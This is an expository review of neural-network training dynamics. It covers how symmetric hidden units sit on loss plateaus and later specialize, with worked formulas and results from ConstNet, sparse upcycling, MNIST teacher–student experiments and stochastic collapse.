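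Averaging the same-numbered unit over several runs is meaningless, since permutation symmetry makes the numbering arbitrary. Bali and colleagues instead match each head with the most similar one in the same layer of another run. But taking the best of many candidates raises the similarity expected by chance. When they allowed matches from any layer, the similarities rose slightly simply because there were more heads to choose from.

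## Random and identical starting weights

Permutation symmetry holds whatever the weights are, so it can't be used to tell whether two units are alike in a particular run. Researchers normally start training from random weights, and two units with hundreds of weights each will almost never start with the same ones. If units are alike before they diverge, they must be alike in some way other than having the same weights.

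### Three meanings of symmetry

Suppose a network outputs $f=\sum_i a_i\,g(J_i\cdot\xi)$, where $a_i$ is the outgoing weight of unit $i$, and the loss is half the squared difference between $f$ and the target $y$. One step of gradient descent changes the weights of unit $i$ in proportion to

$$\Delta J_i\propto (y-f)\,a_i\,g'(J_i\cdot\xi)\,\xi,\qquad \Delta a_i\propto (y-f)\,g(J_i\cdot\xi).$$

If two units have equal incoming and equal outgoing weights, each gradient descent step changes both units' weights identically, so gradient descent alone can never separate them. If only the incoming weights are equal, the different outgoing weights $a_i$ separate the units at the first step. In the soft committee machine, every outgoing weight is fixed at 1, so two units with equal incoming weights stay equal throughout training.

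Random starting weights are symmetric in a weaker sense than identical ones. Every unit's weights come from the same distribution, so before the draw each unit has the same chance of ending up in any given role. This symmetry holds across possible runs, but in any single run the units differ from the start, and the cosine between their weights is near its chance baseline.

On the theory's plateau, units have equal roles, even if their weight vectors differ. Units with random weights don't have equal roles in any useful sense, because they have hardly any role yet, so training has to produce this equality. Finding dissimilar units in an untrained network therefore doesn't contradict the theory, and starting an experiment with identical units skips the step in which training makes their roles equal.

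### How long a plateau should last

With random starting weights, all student units overlap almost equally with any given teacher unit, and this near-symmetry makes a long plateau possible. If a student vector and a teacher vector both have length 1 and $N$ random entries, each entry is about $1/\sqrt N$ in size. Their overlap is then a sum of $N$ terms of size about $1/N$ with random signs, which is typically about $\sqrt N\cdot 1/N=1/\sqrt N$. With 10,000 inputs, the overlaps of different student units with the same teacher unit differ by only about 0.01.

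On the plateau this small lean toward one assignment of roles grows exponentially. If $\lambda$ is its growth rate and $t$ is the training time, the lean is about $e^{\lambda t}/\sqrt N$. The units have specialized when it reaches a size of about 1, which happens when $e^{\lambda t}=\sqrt N$, or

$$t_{\text{escape}}\approx\frac{\ln N}{2\lambda}.$$

The drop in loss is proportional to the square of the lean, so only 1 percent of the eventual drop has happened when the lean is 0.1. The lean must still grow tenfold, which takes a time of $2.3/\lambda$ for any $N$. The next table adds the number of training examples for two student units, two teacher units and a learning rate of 0.1, using Saad and Solla's time constant. Time here is the number of examples divided by $N$.

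| Inputs $N$ | Starting lean | Escape time | Share of that time before the loss visibly drops | Examples until escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | $2.3/\lambda$ | none | 35,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | $4.6/\lambda$ | half | 7 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | $6.9/\lambda$ | two thirds | 1 billion |

Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to a million only triples the escape time in units of $1/\lambda$. A plateau that is long compared with the split that follows it is therefore a feature of extremely large networks, or of unusually symmetric starts. A unit that reads the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit has an estimated escape time of $3.3/\lambda$, of which less than a third would look flat.

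These are estimates up to a constant, and the constant matters at such sizes. Tamboli's students had only 100 inputs and a head start toward specialization, yet their error did pause while the overlaps were equal. Worschech and Rosenow (2024), in *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra*, use a more complete formula, which Biehl, Riegler and Wöhler derived heuristically in 1996:

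$$\text{plateau length}=\frac1\lambda\Big(D-\tfrac12\ln\sigma^2+\tfrac12\ln N\Big).$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the student's starting weights when the teacher's weights have variance 1, and $D$ is a constant of order one. Making the starting weights 100 times smaller lengthens the plateau by $4.6/\lambda$, the same amount as multiplying the number of inputs by 10,000. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* also relates the plateau's length to the logarithm of the variance of the starting overlaps.

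Saad and Solla drew the initial overlaps for their curves from between 0 and $10^{-12}$, although they note that random vectors would have overlaps of order $1/\sqrt N$. Random weights would produce such small overlaps only with about $10^{24}$ inputs. By the logarithmic estimate, the escape then takes about $28/\lambda$, six times as long as with 10,000 inputs. The long, flat plateau in those curves correctly solves the equations, but a real network is unlikely to stay on a plateau for that long.

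The plateau's length also varies from run to run. In the two-unit case, the starting lean is approximately a Gaussian random number. In about 8 percent of runs, its magnitude is less than a tenth of its standard deviation, which makes the plateau at least $2.3/\lambda$ longer than if the lean had started at one standard deviation. On the same task, one run can therefore have a clear plateau while another has hardly any.

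Real data can shorten the plateau much further. In the basic theory, the inputs vary equally in all directions, but in photographs and many other kinds of data, a few directions carry much of the variance. Worschech and Rosenow gave the inputs variances that fall as a power law, with $L$ distinct values. For a student and teacher with two hidden units each and 1,024 inputs, the plateau shortened and eventually disappeared as $L$ increased.

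This follows from their formula for the growth rate $\lambda$, which is proportional to the average squared variance if the teacher's vectors stay uncorrelated on the new inputs. Suppose 1 percent of the directions have a variance of 50.5 and the rest have a variance of 0.5. The average variance is still 1, but the average squared variance is about 26, so the lean grows about 26 times as fast as it would if every direction had a variance of 1. For large networks with a power-law spectrum, Worschech and Rosenow find that the escape time scales as $M^2/(\eta L)$, where $M$ is the number of hidden units and $\eta$ is the learning rate. They also find that the student's overlaps with different teacher units settle at different values, so the roles are no longer perfectly equal even on the plateau.

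The equations that produce a plateau for independent inputs can produce a smooth curve for correlated ones. A real training run without a plateau would therefore lack the predicted signature, but it would not necessarily contradict the mechanism behind it. This makes the theory harder to refute with real data and means finding a plateau is more informative than not finding one.

A flat loss curve isn't enough for a positive result either, since a network can stall for many reasons. A better test is to change how different the units are at the start. If the units are escaping from a symmetric state, making their initial differences ten times smaller should delay the split by $2.3/\lambda$, and another factor of ten should delay it by the same amount again. There is no reason to expect this pattern if the stall has another cause, such as a feature that is hard for any unit to learn. Shrinking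 all the weights would also change the size of the signals in the network, so it is better to start with identical units and add a controlled amount of noise.

### ConstNet

In *Beyond Signal Propagation*, Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020) built ConstNet, a convolutional network in which all channels of a layer compute the same thing at the start of training. They based it on Wide-ResNet, a standard image classifier with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that the signal gets through even if the layer's own weights are all zero.

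ConstNet has about 17 million weights, and none of their starting values are random. Its first convolution averages the three color channels of the image and sends identical copies of the result to all its output channels. The next twelve convolutions have skip connections, and all their weights start at zero. Where the network becomes wider, each new channel starts as the average of all the old ones. The final layer, which turns the channels into class scores, also starts at zero.

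Each skip connection in Wide-ResNet normally spans two convolutions. Blumenfeld and colleagues had to reduce this to one, because two consecutive layers whose weights start at zero block each other's gradients, so neither would ever change.

After 300 epochs of training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, ConstNet classified 95.37 percent of the test images correctly from the identical start and 95.40 percent from an ordinary random start. This difference is smaller than the variation between runs. In smaller comparisons on two other image collections, test accuracy from the two starts also differed by no more than about one percentage point.

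According to the gradient argument above, identical channels should have stayed identical, but rounding differences on the graphics processor (GPU) separated them. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can change from one execution to the next, and rounding makes the result depend on the order. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, $(10^8+1)-10^8$ gives 0, while $(10^8-10^8)+1$ gives 1. Two channels that should receive the same update can therefore receive slightly different ones.

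When Blumenfeld and colleagues forced the GPU to compute deterministically, accuracy fell to 24.79 percent. Guessing would give 10 percent, so the network still learned something. A layer of identical channels is equivalent to a layer with a single channel, and even a network that narrow can learn crude differences between images. *Is Feature Diversity Necessary in Neural Network Initialization?* (Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry, 2019) reported exactly 10 percent for the deterministic run in an earlier version of the experiment, which used a higher learning rate, among other differences.

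Dropout can also separate the channels. It sets a random fraction of activations to zero at each training step, so identical channels receive different updates. The following accuracies are from shorter runs of 200 epochs, all from identical starts:

| GPU and number format | GPU noise | No dropout | 0.1% dropout | 1% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX-1080, 32-bit | on | 94.09% | 94.83% | 94.80% |
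| GTX-1080, 32-bit | off | 24.96% | 92.72% | 92.99% |
| RTX-2080, 32-bit | on | 77.81% | 94.78% | 94.82% |
| RTX-2080, 32-bit | off | 24.80% | 92.69% | 92.58% |
| RTX-2080, 16-bit | on | 38.61% | 94.58% | 94.62% |
| RTX-2080, 16-bit | off | 22.55% | 91.99% | 92.55% |

Dropping one activation in a thousand fixed every failed configuration. Without GPU noise, a gap of about two percentage points remained because Blumenfeld and colleagues did not apply dropout to the first convolution, which left nothing to separate its filters. Applying dropout to all layers closed the gap.

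GPU noise alone is less dependable than the 95 percent figure suggests. On the GTX-1080, about a third of the runs separated their channels so slowly that they had not fully recovered after 200 epochs. On the RTX-2080, more than half ended below 80 percent accuracy. Some runs stayed at 10 percent for a random number of epochs before they began to learn.

These delays resemble the theory's plateau more closely than any other part of the experiment does. While the channels are identical, accuracy is stuck at chance, and the length of the wait is random. The logarithmic estimate suggests roughly why the wait can be long. Rounding to 32 bits produces relative errors of about $6\times10^{-8}$, which take about $17/\lambda$ to grow to a size of 1. Random filters with 576 weights start with differences of about $1/24$, which take about $3/\lambda$ to grow to the same size. But this comparison assumes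 $\lambda$ is the same in both cases and ignores the new errors the GPU adds at every step.

The 16-bit result doesn't fit this simple explanation. Accuracy was much lower, even though coarser numbers have larger rounding errors, which should make the channels separate sooner. Perhaps coarse rounding also erases small differences before they can grow. Blumenfeld and colleagues conclude only that the noise was insufficient.

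To track the separation, they measured $C_f$, the mean cosine between the incoming weights of all pairs of filters in a layer. They computed the same mean for the weights applied to each input channel. The cosine is undefined for all-zero filters, and they count it as 1, so $C_f$ begins at 1 from the identical start. It begins near 0 from a random start.

In almost every layer, $C_f$ eventually reached similar values from random and identical starting weights. Blumenfeld and colleagues infer that gradient descent tends toward a certain degree of diversity among the filters, however diverse they were at the start. But $C_f$ is an average over all pairs, so a few filters could remain duplicates without changing it much.

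During the first three epochs, the channels separated similarly in layers of the same width, but not across layers of different widths. Blumenfeld and colleagues suspect that the averaging steps between widths cause this, because averaging removes most of the small differences that would otherwise spread from one group of layers to the next.

They tested this directly with a second network, LeakyNet, which has no skip connections and uses a leaky ReLU that lets a small part of each negative sum through. Each of its 13 convolutions starts out either passing every channel on unchanged or replacing every channel with the average of all channels. If the channels are identical, the two kinds of layer have the same output. But averaging $n$ channels shrinks independent differences between them by a factor of about $\sqrt n$, or 25 for 640 channels.

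LeakyNet reached 94.1 percent on CIFAR-10 with no averaging layers, compared with 95.6 percent from a random start. It reached 87.9 percent with five averaging layers, 44.9 percent with seven, and 29.8 percent with thirteen. In each of the last three cases, at least one layer's filters were still practically identical after training. The network remained symmetric throughout the first 1,000 steps when every layer was an averaging layer. LeakyNet's filters also ended with different mean cosines from those of a randomly started network, so the agreement seen in ConstNet is not general.

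Blumenfeld and colleagues describe the state with identical features as extremely unstable. That is true of ConstNet with dropout, but the GPU results and LeakyNet show that the features can diverge too slowly to help within a normal training run. Starting from zero also had two drawbacks that final accuracy does not reflect. Learning typically lagged a few epochs behind the random start, and it failed completely at high learning rates that the randomly started network could handle.

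As evidence about the predicted signature, ConstNet covers only the escape. Its channels were alike because Blumenfeld and colleagues made them so, and the randomly started version did not have to pass through a similar state to reach the same accuracy. They also do not plot accuracy against filter similarity for the delayed runs, which would show whether learning begins at the moment the channels separate. The matching final values do carry a practical warning, however. A trained network may contain no trace of whether its units were once identical, so only early checkpoints can answer that question. (Units can also become more alike as training goes on, as happens in some convolutional networks.)

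### Copied hidden units on MNIST

The same researchers tested a less extreme symmetry in a two-layer ReLU network that classifies MNIST digits. They drew incoming weights for a limited number of distinct hidden units and copied each set several times. The outgoing weights were random, so the copies affected the output differently. As the expression for $\Delta J_i$ shows, these copies receive different updates from the first step, even without noise.

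This was not enough to make the copies as useful as independent units. After 7,500 training steps, test error averaged over 30 runs was higher when fewer units had been distinct at the start. Adding copies improved accuracy up to a point in small networks, but some results suggest that wide networks would have done better without them.

Blumenfeld and colleagues then mixed a random part into each copy's incoming weights. When the random part was 1 percent of the mixture, the penalty disappeared.

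It is unclear why so little noise helps. The unequal outgoing weights already separate the copies, and one would expect them to produce a difference of 1 percent early in training. Blumenfeld and colleagues measured only the error at the end of training, not how the similarity between copies changed. The experiment therefore shows that identical starting units can raise the final error and that slight noise prevents this, but not whether the copies went through a plateau or separated gradually.

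### Experts copied from one dense layer

Some large language models also start training with identical parts. In a transformer, each attention layer is followed by a feed-forward layer, a small two-layer network that processes every token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of these layers with several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router. The router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the highest-scoring ones. This adds weights without a matching increase in computation and lets the experts divide the work.

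In *Sparse Upcycling* (2022), Komatsuzaki and colleagues introduced a way to build such a model with little compute. They took a trained dense model, meaning one with ordinary feed-forward layers, and replaced half of those layers with sets of experts. Each expert began as an exact copy of the layer it replaced, while the router started with random weights.

The experts are identical at the start, but the random router sends them different tokens, so each expert receives its own updates from the first step. Komatsuzaki and colleagues give this as the reason the copies diverge. In this respect, upcycled experts are more like the copied MNIST units with unequal outgoing weights than like the channels of ConstNet, which depend on rounding errors or dropout to diverge.

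In one model, every expert started as a copy of the trained dense layer. In an otherwise identical model, the experts started from random weights. Both trained for up to seven more epochs after the dense model's original fourteen, using the same amount of compute. The model with random experts took a long time to catch up, regardless of the number of experts. Copying the dense layer into only some experts and starting the others from random weights also did worse than copying it into all of them. At least for training runs of this length, keeping what the dense layer has learned helps more than starting with diverse experts.

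*A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) summarizes the Skywork-MoE project's analysis of how similar experts remain during training. In upcycled models, the average similarity between experts declined throughout training, and models with more similar experts tended to perform worse. In models trained from scratch, the similarity stayed minimal.

In the predicted signature, experts first learn the same thing, so finding that randomly started experts are never similar would count against it. This evidence is weaker if the similarity is measured between weights, because reordering an expert's hidden units doesn't change the function it computes. Two experts trained from different random weights could compute the same function with their hidden units in different orders, and the cosine between their weights would still be close to zero. Comparing the experts' outputs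 on the same tokens would detect such duplicates.

Copied experts have the opposite problem. They start with their hidden units in the same order, so comparing weights makes sense, but the weights they inherited can dominate the result. Suppose each expert's weights are $W_0+\Delta_e$, where $W_0$ is the original dense layer and $\Delta_e$ is what expert $e$ has learned since. If the changes are all of the same length and at right angles to each other and to $W_0$, the cosine between two experts is

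$$\frac{\|W_0\|^2}{\|W_0\|^2+\|\Delta_e\|^2}.$$

When the changes are a tenth as long as $W_0$, the cosine similarity between the experts' weights is 0.99, even though the experts have learned entirely unrelated things. When the changes are half as long, it is 0.8. Independent drift would therefore produce a steady decline in similarity. Such a decline demonstrates differentiation, but the cosine between the changes would be a more sensitive measure of when differentiation begins. Showing specialization would also require evidence that the differences between experts reduce the loss.

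The link between high similarity and poor performance is suggestive, but it does not establish which causes the other. Experts may remain similar because the model is training badly for some other reason.

Several methods make the copies differ from the start. Komatsuzaki and colleagues tried adding Gaussian noise to the experts' weights, according to *Sparse Upcycling* (2024), a later paper with the same main title as theirs. *SPRI* (2026) lists more recent approaches, including noise injection, partial replacement of each expert's weights with new random values, and drop-based construction, citing work from 2024 and 2025 by Yang, Muennighoff, Nakamura and their colleagues. It argues that exact copies lack diversity but that unstructured changes can damage what the dense model has learned, especially without enough further training to repair it.

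SPRI's own method uses the trained weights, rather than random noise, to make the experts differ. It takes the singular value decomposition of the original layer's weight matrix, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple matrices ordered by size. It then gives the experts different additions built from parts of that decomposition.

Another approach uses different data to make the experts differ. Branch-Train-MiX, which *SPRI* describes, trains several copies of the dense model separately and then combines their feed-forward layers as experts. Its advantage over plain copies may be temporary. *Sparse Upcycling* (2024) cites a finding that experts prepared on different data lose much of their lead as training continues, which suggests that plain copies need more training rather than different starting weights.

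EvoMoE, one of the methods in the *Survey on Mixture of Experts*, is designed to follow the order that the theory predicts. It first trains a single expert to learn what all tokens have in common, then creates several different experts from it and trains them together with a router that gradually becomes more selective. The method shows that learning the shared part first can work, but because its designers decide when the split happens, it doesn't show that the same sequence would happen in ordinary training.

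## Small networks trained on handwritten digits

The real-data experiment closest to the theory keeps the two-layer network but replaces its random inputs with MNIST digits. In these experiments, the loss usually fell without an obvious plateau. This is consistent with the theory, in which the plateau depends on how the inputs vary and can be too low or too short to notice with inputs like MNIST images.

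### How the input spectrum enters the equations

The spectrum of a data set is the list of eigenvalues of its covariance matrix $C$, which are the variances of the inputs along the eigenvectors of $C$. In Saad and Solla's model, every eigenvalue is 1. Yoshida and Okada (2020), in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, derived the equations for any spectrum.

The overlaps now have $C$ in the middle, for example $R_{in}=J_i^\top C B_n$. They are still the covariances of the units' sums, so the arcsine formula for the error does not change, but the dynamics do. Each example moves $J_i$ along the input $\xi$, so the average update is a combination of $CB_n$ and $CJ_k$ rather than of $B_n$ and $J_k$. The change in $J_i^\top C B_n$ then depends on overlaps with $C^2$ in the middle, the change in those depends on overlaps with $C^3$, and so on. The chain ends because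 a covariance matrix with $d$ distinct eigenvalues satisfies a polynomial equation of degree $d$, which expresses $C^d$ in terms of lower powers. Yoshida and Okada get a closed system with $d$ sets of overlaps.

They solved it numerically for two student and two teacher units. When they gave all directions the same variance and lowered it, the plateau became longer and lower. The arcsine formula and Worschech and Rosenow's formula for the escape time (rescaled to outgoing weights of 1) give the size of this effect. With a variance of 1, the plateau lies at 3.5 percent of the initial error, and the lean toward specialization grows 2.7-fold every $15N/\eta$ examples. With a variance of 0.112, the average that Yoshida and Okada give for MNIST, the plateau lies at 0.13 percent of the initial error, and the same growth takes about $2{,}900N/\eta$ examples. With a variance of 15.9, their average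 for Iris, a small collection of flower measurements, the plateau lies at 20 percent, and the same growth takes $0.3N/\eta$ examples.

Yoshida and Okada then kept the average variance at 1 and gave half the directions a larger variance than the other half. Widening the gap between the two variances shortens the plateau because it raises the average squared variance.

Real data can be far more uneven than this. The averages of 0.112 and 15.9 match the mean squared inputs of the two data sets, so Yoshida and Okada apparently did not subtract the mean, although the theory assumes a mean of zero. Without that subtraction, the average digit acts as a strong direction shared by nearly all the images.

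### Equal variances and one dominant direction

Suppose there are 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, and the two teacher vectors are orthogonal with length 1. In the isotropic case, every direction has variance 1. In the uneven case, one direction has variance 392, half of the total, and each of the others has variance 0.5.

A typical teacher vector has a component of size $1/\sqrt{784}=1/28$ along the strong direction. This component contributes $392/784=0.5$ to each of $T_{11}$ and $T_{22}$, and the weak directions contribute the other half, so both remain 1. But the teacher's two sums are now correlated, with $T_{12}=0.5$ if the two vectors' components along the strong direction have the same sign and $T_{12}=-0.5$ if they have opposite signs. Worschech and Rosenow's formulas then give the following values.

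| | Equal variances | Strong direction, same sign | Strong direction, opposite signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error with zero weights | 0.333 | 0.494 | 0.172 |
| All entries of $R$ on the plateau | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| All entries of $Q$ on the plateau | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Error on the plateau | 0.0116 | 0.0048 | 0.0129 |
| Examples for the lean to grow 2.7-fold | $15N/\eta$ | $43N/\eta$ | $0.07N/\eta$ |
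| $Q_{12}$ after specialization | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The growth rate of the lean is proportional to $\frac12(B_1-B_2)^\top C^2(B_1-B_2)$, so it depends on how much the inputs vary in the directions that distinguish the teacher's units. If the components of $B_1$ and $B_2$ along the strong direction have the same sign, that direction cancels out of $B_1-B_2$. The student quickly learns what the teacher's units have in common, which removes 99 percent of the error, but then has only the weak directions to distinguish them. The loss falls more steeply at first, then reaches a plateau that is lower and almost three times as long.

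When the signs are opposite, the teacher's units differ mainly along the strong direction, and the lean grows about 200 times as fast as in the isotropic case. The student needs more than $N/\eta$ examples to learn the part common to both teacher units, so it should start to specialize before it settles on the plateau. Once the student units respond in opposite ways to the strong direction, their updates also differ in every other direction, and they can divide the rest of the task without waiting again.

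A dominant direction can therefore lengthen the plateau or remove it, depending on the labels. Yoshida and Okada conclude that the dynamics depend only on the eigenvalues. That holds when each eigenvalue belongs to very many directions, so that random teacher vectors remain uncorrelated. Worschech and Rosenow found that, with many distinct eigenvalues, the height and length of the plateau can vary between random draws of the weights even in very large networks.

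Specialized units can be correlated, as the last row of the table shows, and this matters for measurements on real networks. With the same sign, the correlation between the student units falls from 1 on the plateau to 0.5, but that 0.5 does not indicate incomplete specialization.

### Loss curves on MNIST

Yoshida and Okada trained a network with 20 ReLU hidden units to classify MNIST digits, repeating the run 100 times from random weights, and saw no plateau. A network with four hidden units did show plateaus on Iris. Because those networks differed in size, Yoshida and Okada also trained the same two-hidden-unit network on inputs from Iris, MNIST and a Gaussian distribution, with labels supplied by a teacher network. The plateau was again conspicuous with Iris inputs but not with MNIST inputs. They suggest that training on MNIST may involve a plateau so long and low that it looks like the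 end of training. Overlaps could have settled this, at least for the runs with a teacher, but they do not report any for MNIST.

In *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks* (2019), Goldt, Mézard and colleagues directly compared learning on MNIST with learning on the theory's standard task. They trained a network with three error-function units to tell odd digits from even ones, and trained the same network on Gaussian inputs labeled by a teacher with four hidden units. On the Gaussian task, the test error stayed constant for a long time and then dropped suddenly. On MNIST it had no plateau, whether they trained both layers or only the first.

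In the final 2020 version of the paper, Goldt and colleagues report that MNIST does produce a plateau, which becomes visible when networks of different widths are compared. Identical hidden units act as one, so the error of a network with a single hidden unit indicates how well a wider network can do before its units specialize. On the odd–even task, the error of networks of every width first fell to about that of the single-unit network. The error of the wider networks then fell further, and the widest network ended with the lowest error. They saw the same pattern on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, and on CIFAR-10.

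This supports the parts of the predicted signature that concern the loss, but the evidence about the units is indirect because the comparison uses only test errors, averaged over ten runs for MNIST. Two networks can make the same number of errors on different images, and a wide network could match the single-unit error while its units already differ. A stricter test would compare the two networks' outputs image by image where their test errors match, and measure the correlation between the wide network's hidden units as its error begins to diverge from the single-unit network's.

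The starting weights may also have contributed to the missing plateau in the 2019 experiments. The error-function networks started with weights of variance 1, and smaller starting weights should lengthen the plateau.

### The hidden manifold model

To explain the difference between digits and Gaussian inputs, Goldt and colleagues proposed the hidden manifold model. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, but estimates of the number of independent ways in which the digits vary are around 14. The model imitates this by drawing a few random latent variables $c_1,\dots,c_D$, combining them linearly into $N$ numbers, and applying a nonlinear function to each number:

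$$\xi_i=f\Big(\frac1{\sqrt D}\sum_{r=1}^D F_{ir}\,c_r\Big).$$

The fixed matrix $F$ determines how the latent variables $c$ appear in the input $\xi$. A teacher network computes the label from $c$, while the student network receives only $\xi$. This resembles digit recognition, where the label depends on the shape drawn rather than on an arbitrary function of all the pixels.

In the 2019 experiments, this model produced a loss curve without a plateau, as MNIST did. The plateau returned when Goldt and colleagues kept the structured inputs but had the teacher compute its labels directly from $\xi$, so structured inputs alone were not enough to remove it.

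Yoshida and Okada found an inconspicuous plateau with MNIST inputs and teacher labels, which seems to contradict this. The difference probably comes from the scale of the inputs. Goldt and colleagues used the sign function for $f$, so each input was 1 or −1, with a mean square of 1. The MNIST inputs had a mean square of only 0.112, which makes the plateau much lower.

The 2020 version also contains a theory of learning in this model. The inputs are not Gaussian, but each hidden unit receives a sum of very many weakly correlated terms. These sums still follow a Gaussian distribution as long as the student's weights do not line up too closely with $F$, so the overlaps again obey a closed set of equations. The solution closely matched a single training run with 10,000 inputs, 100 latent variables, and two hidden units in each network. All student–teacher overlaps were similar until about 100,000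 examples. Then each student unit aligned with one teacher unit, while the overlap between the two student units decayed.

That decay is the most useful result for work on real images, because researchers can measure it without a teacher. Goldt and colleagues separate the overlap between student units into an ambient part $W$, the scaled inner product of their weight vectors, and a latent part $\Sigma$, the same product after projecting the vectors onto the latent variables. When $f$ is the sign function, the covariance of the units' sums is

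$$Q\approx0.36\,W+0.64\,\Sigma.$$

On real data $\Sigma$ is unknown, but $W$ and $Q$ are both measurable, and in the model both should show the split.

$Q$ is probably the safer choice. In the 2019 experiments, pairs of networks with at least three hidden units, trained separately on MNIST, disagreed about test digits roughly as often as they made errors. They disagreed much more on random Gaussian inputs, and this disagreement grew with network width. Weights that matter only for inputs unlike digits have little effect on the training loss. In the extreme case, where a pixel is black in every image, the weights attached to it never change from their random starting values. Such weights dilute $W$ and can make units look less alike than they are on actual digits.

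Goldt and colleagues also trained students with more units than the teacher. With six student units and two teacher units, several student units specialized to the same teacher unit. Successful training can therefore leave some pairs of units nearly identical, so counting duplicates in a finished network is a poor test of whether specialization occurred.

### Specialization without a plateau

Units can specialize even when the loss curve is smooth. In Worschech and Rosenow's runs where the plateau disappeared, the error still went toward zero. A student network with as many units as its teacher can reach zero error only if each of its units matches a different teacher unit, so the units in these runs had specialized.

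An uneven spectrum also makes the drop in error after specialization much harder to see. For inputs with a power-law spectrum, Worschech and Rosenow find that this error falls as a power of training time, with exponent $\beta/(1+\beta)$, where $\beta$ describes how steeply the eigenvalues decline. They estimate $\beta\approx0.3$ for CIFAR-5m, a large collection of CIFAR-like images. The exponent is then about 0.23, so halving the error takes about 20 times as much training. With equal variances, the error falls exponentially after specialization.

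Many abrupt transitions can also add up to a smooth loss curve. In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) analyzed a student network learning from a teacher with many hidden units of unequal importance, on isotropic Gaussian inputs. The student learned each teacher unit abruptly, but at different times, and the total loss followed a smooth power law. Suppose that the teacher has 100 units and that their contributions to the loss fall as $1/p^2$, where $p$ is the unit's rank. Learning the tenth unit then removes only 0.6 percent of the initial loss. The activation functions in this analysis have no linear or quadratic part, which leaves out the simple shared component that Saad and Solla's units learn first. The result does not show that the units were alike before the abrupt transitions.

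Afanah and Rosenow find that, for a large but finite number of ReLU units, the error declines steadily as the amount of data grows, even before the units specialize.

Tracking the units themselves avoids these problems, but recent work that tracks them over time mostly uses artificial data. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) plots the test loss beside the moments of the student–teacher overlaps in networks with 200 hidden units and 50 inputs. At first the overlaps follow a normal distribution, which the first two moments describe completely. Specialization begins when a few overlaps become large and the higher moments grow.

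*An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) describes a network with one convolutional layer of 32 filters that learns to classify MNIST from very small starting weights. The overview compares the cosines between filters at the start of training with those when training accuracy reaches 100 percent. The filters show no grouping at the start, but by the end they form blocks of similar filters, and the blocks are even clearer in the filters' outputs. Because each filter has only nine weights, a single pair could have a cosine of around 0.8 by chance, but chance alone would not produce whole blocks.

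Training made this network's filters more alike, as the theory predicts for the approach to the plateau. The blocks also resemble the groups of student units that Goldt and colleagues found matching the same teacher unit. But two checkpoints aren't enough to tell whether all 32 filters first became alike and then split into groups, or gathered into separate groups from the beginning. Only the first sequence would match the predicted signature, and testing for it would require cosines and losses from many checkpoints between these two.

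## Convolutional networks whose units become alike during training

In some convolutional networks, channels start with unrelated random weights, and many are near copies of each other by the end of training. This is the opposite of the change described in the theory, where hidden units begin with nearly equal roles and then become different. Noise in the gradients may make channels alike, and so can very small starting weights. The predicted order of events depends on the cause, because small starting weights make units alike before the loss falls, while noise can keep merging units long after the network has learned to classify well.

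### How gradient noise can merge two units

Two units with equal incoming and equal outgoing weights stay identical, as ConstNet showed, unless something like rounding errors or dropout separates them. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, point out that this holds for any learning rate and any choice of batches, because the two units receive equal gradients from every training example. They call the set of weight settings in which two given units are identical an invariant set, because gradient descent never leaves it. A layer of 512 channels has 130,816 pairs, each with its own invariant set. A unit whose weights are all zero also keeps them at zero if its activation function is zero at zero.

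Random starting weights never lie exactly in one of these sets, so the question is whether training moves toward them. Gradient noise is the difference between the gradient on a random batch and the gradient on the whole training set. Identical units receive identical noise, so the noise acting on the difference between two units must shrink as they become more alike. Chen and colleagues study this with a one-dimensional model, in which $\theta$ can stand for the difference between two units:

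$$d\theta=\mu\,\theta\,dt+\zeta\,\theta\,dB.$$

Here $\mu$ is the rate at which the full gradient makes the difference grow, $\zeta$ is the strength of the noise, and $dB$ is a random increment with mean zero and variance $dt$.

Suppose $\mu=0.1$ and $\zeta=0.5$. In a rough version of the model, a coin flip in each unit of time multiplies the difference by either 1.6 or 0.6. The average factor is 1.1, so the average difference grows by 10 percent per flip. But one flip of each kind multiplies the difference by $1.6\cdot0.6=0.96$, so in a typical run it shrinks. The average grows only because of a few runs in which 1.6 comes up unusually often.

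The exact calculation uses the logarithm of the difference, which drifts at the rate

$$\mu-\frac{\zeta^2}2=0.1-0.125=-0.025.$$

After 100 units of time, the median difference is 8 percent of its starting value, but the average is 22,000 times the starting value. The units merge in most runs, even though separating them would lower the loss. In the next table, $\mu$ stays at 0.1 and the noise varies.

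| Noise $\zeta$ | Drift of the logarithm | Median difference after 100 units of time, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 22,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.055 | 245 |
| 0.45 | −0.001 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | −0.025 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | −0.080 | 0.0003 |

The row without noise describes the escape from the symmetric plateau, with $\mu$ corresponding to the growth rate $\lambda$. In Saad and Solla's limit of very many inputs, the random part of each overlap's change averages out, so a small difference between the units' overlaps always grows. With enough noise, the units can stay alike near the same saddle indefinitely.

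$\zeta^2$ is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so whether the units become alike depends on both settings. Halving the learning rate in the example lowers $\zeta^2$ from 0.25 to 0.125 and changes the drift to $0.1-0.0625=0.0375$, so the units separate.

Chen and colleagues also simulated a loss with two equally good minima on either side of a hump, much like the two ways of assigning two roles to two units. Runs with weak noise gathered around the two minima, but runs with noise above the predicted threshold ended on top of the hump, where the loss between the minima is highest.

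The one-dimensional result is less certain to hold in a real network, because two units can differ in thousands of directions, and noise may shrink some differences while others grow. Chen and colleagues prove a condition that guarantees attraction in many dimensions, but units might also merge when it isn't met. For identical units in particular, they give only a simulation of a two-unit network on artificial data. The two units merged faster with more noise or a higher learning rate, but stopped merging when the learning rate exceeded a threshold.

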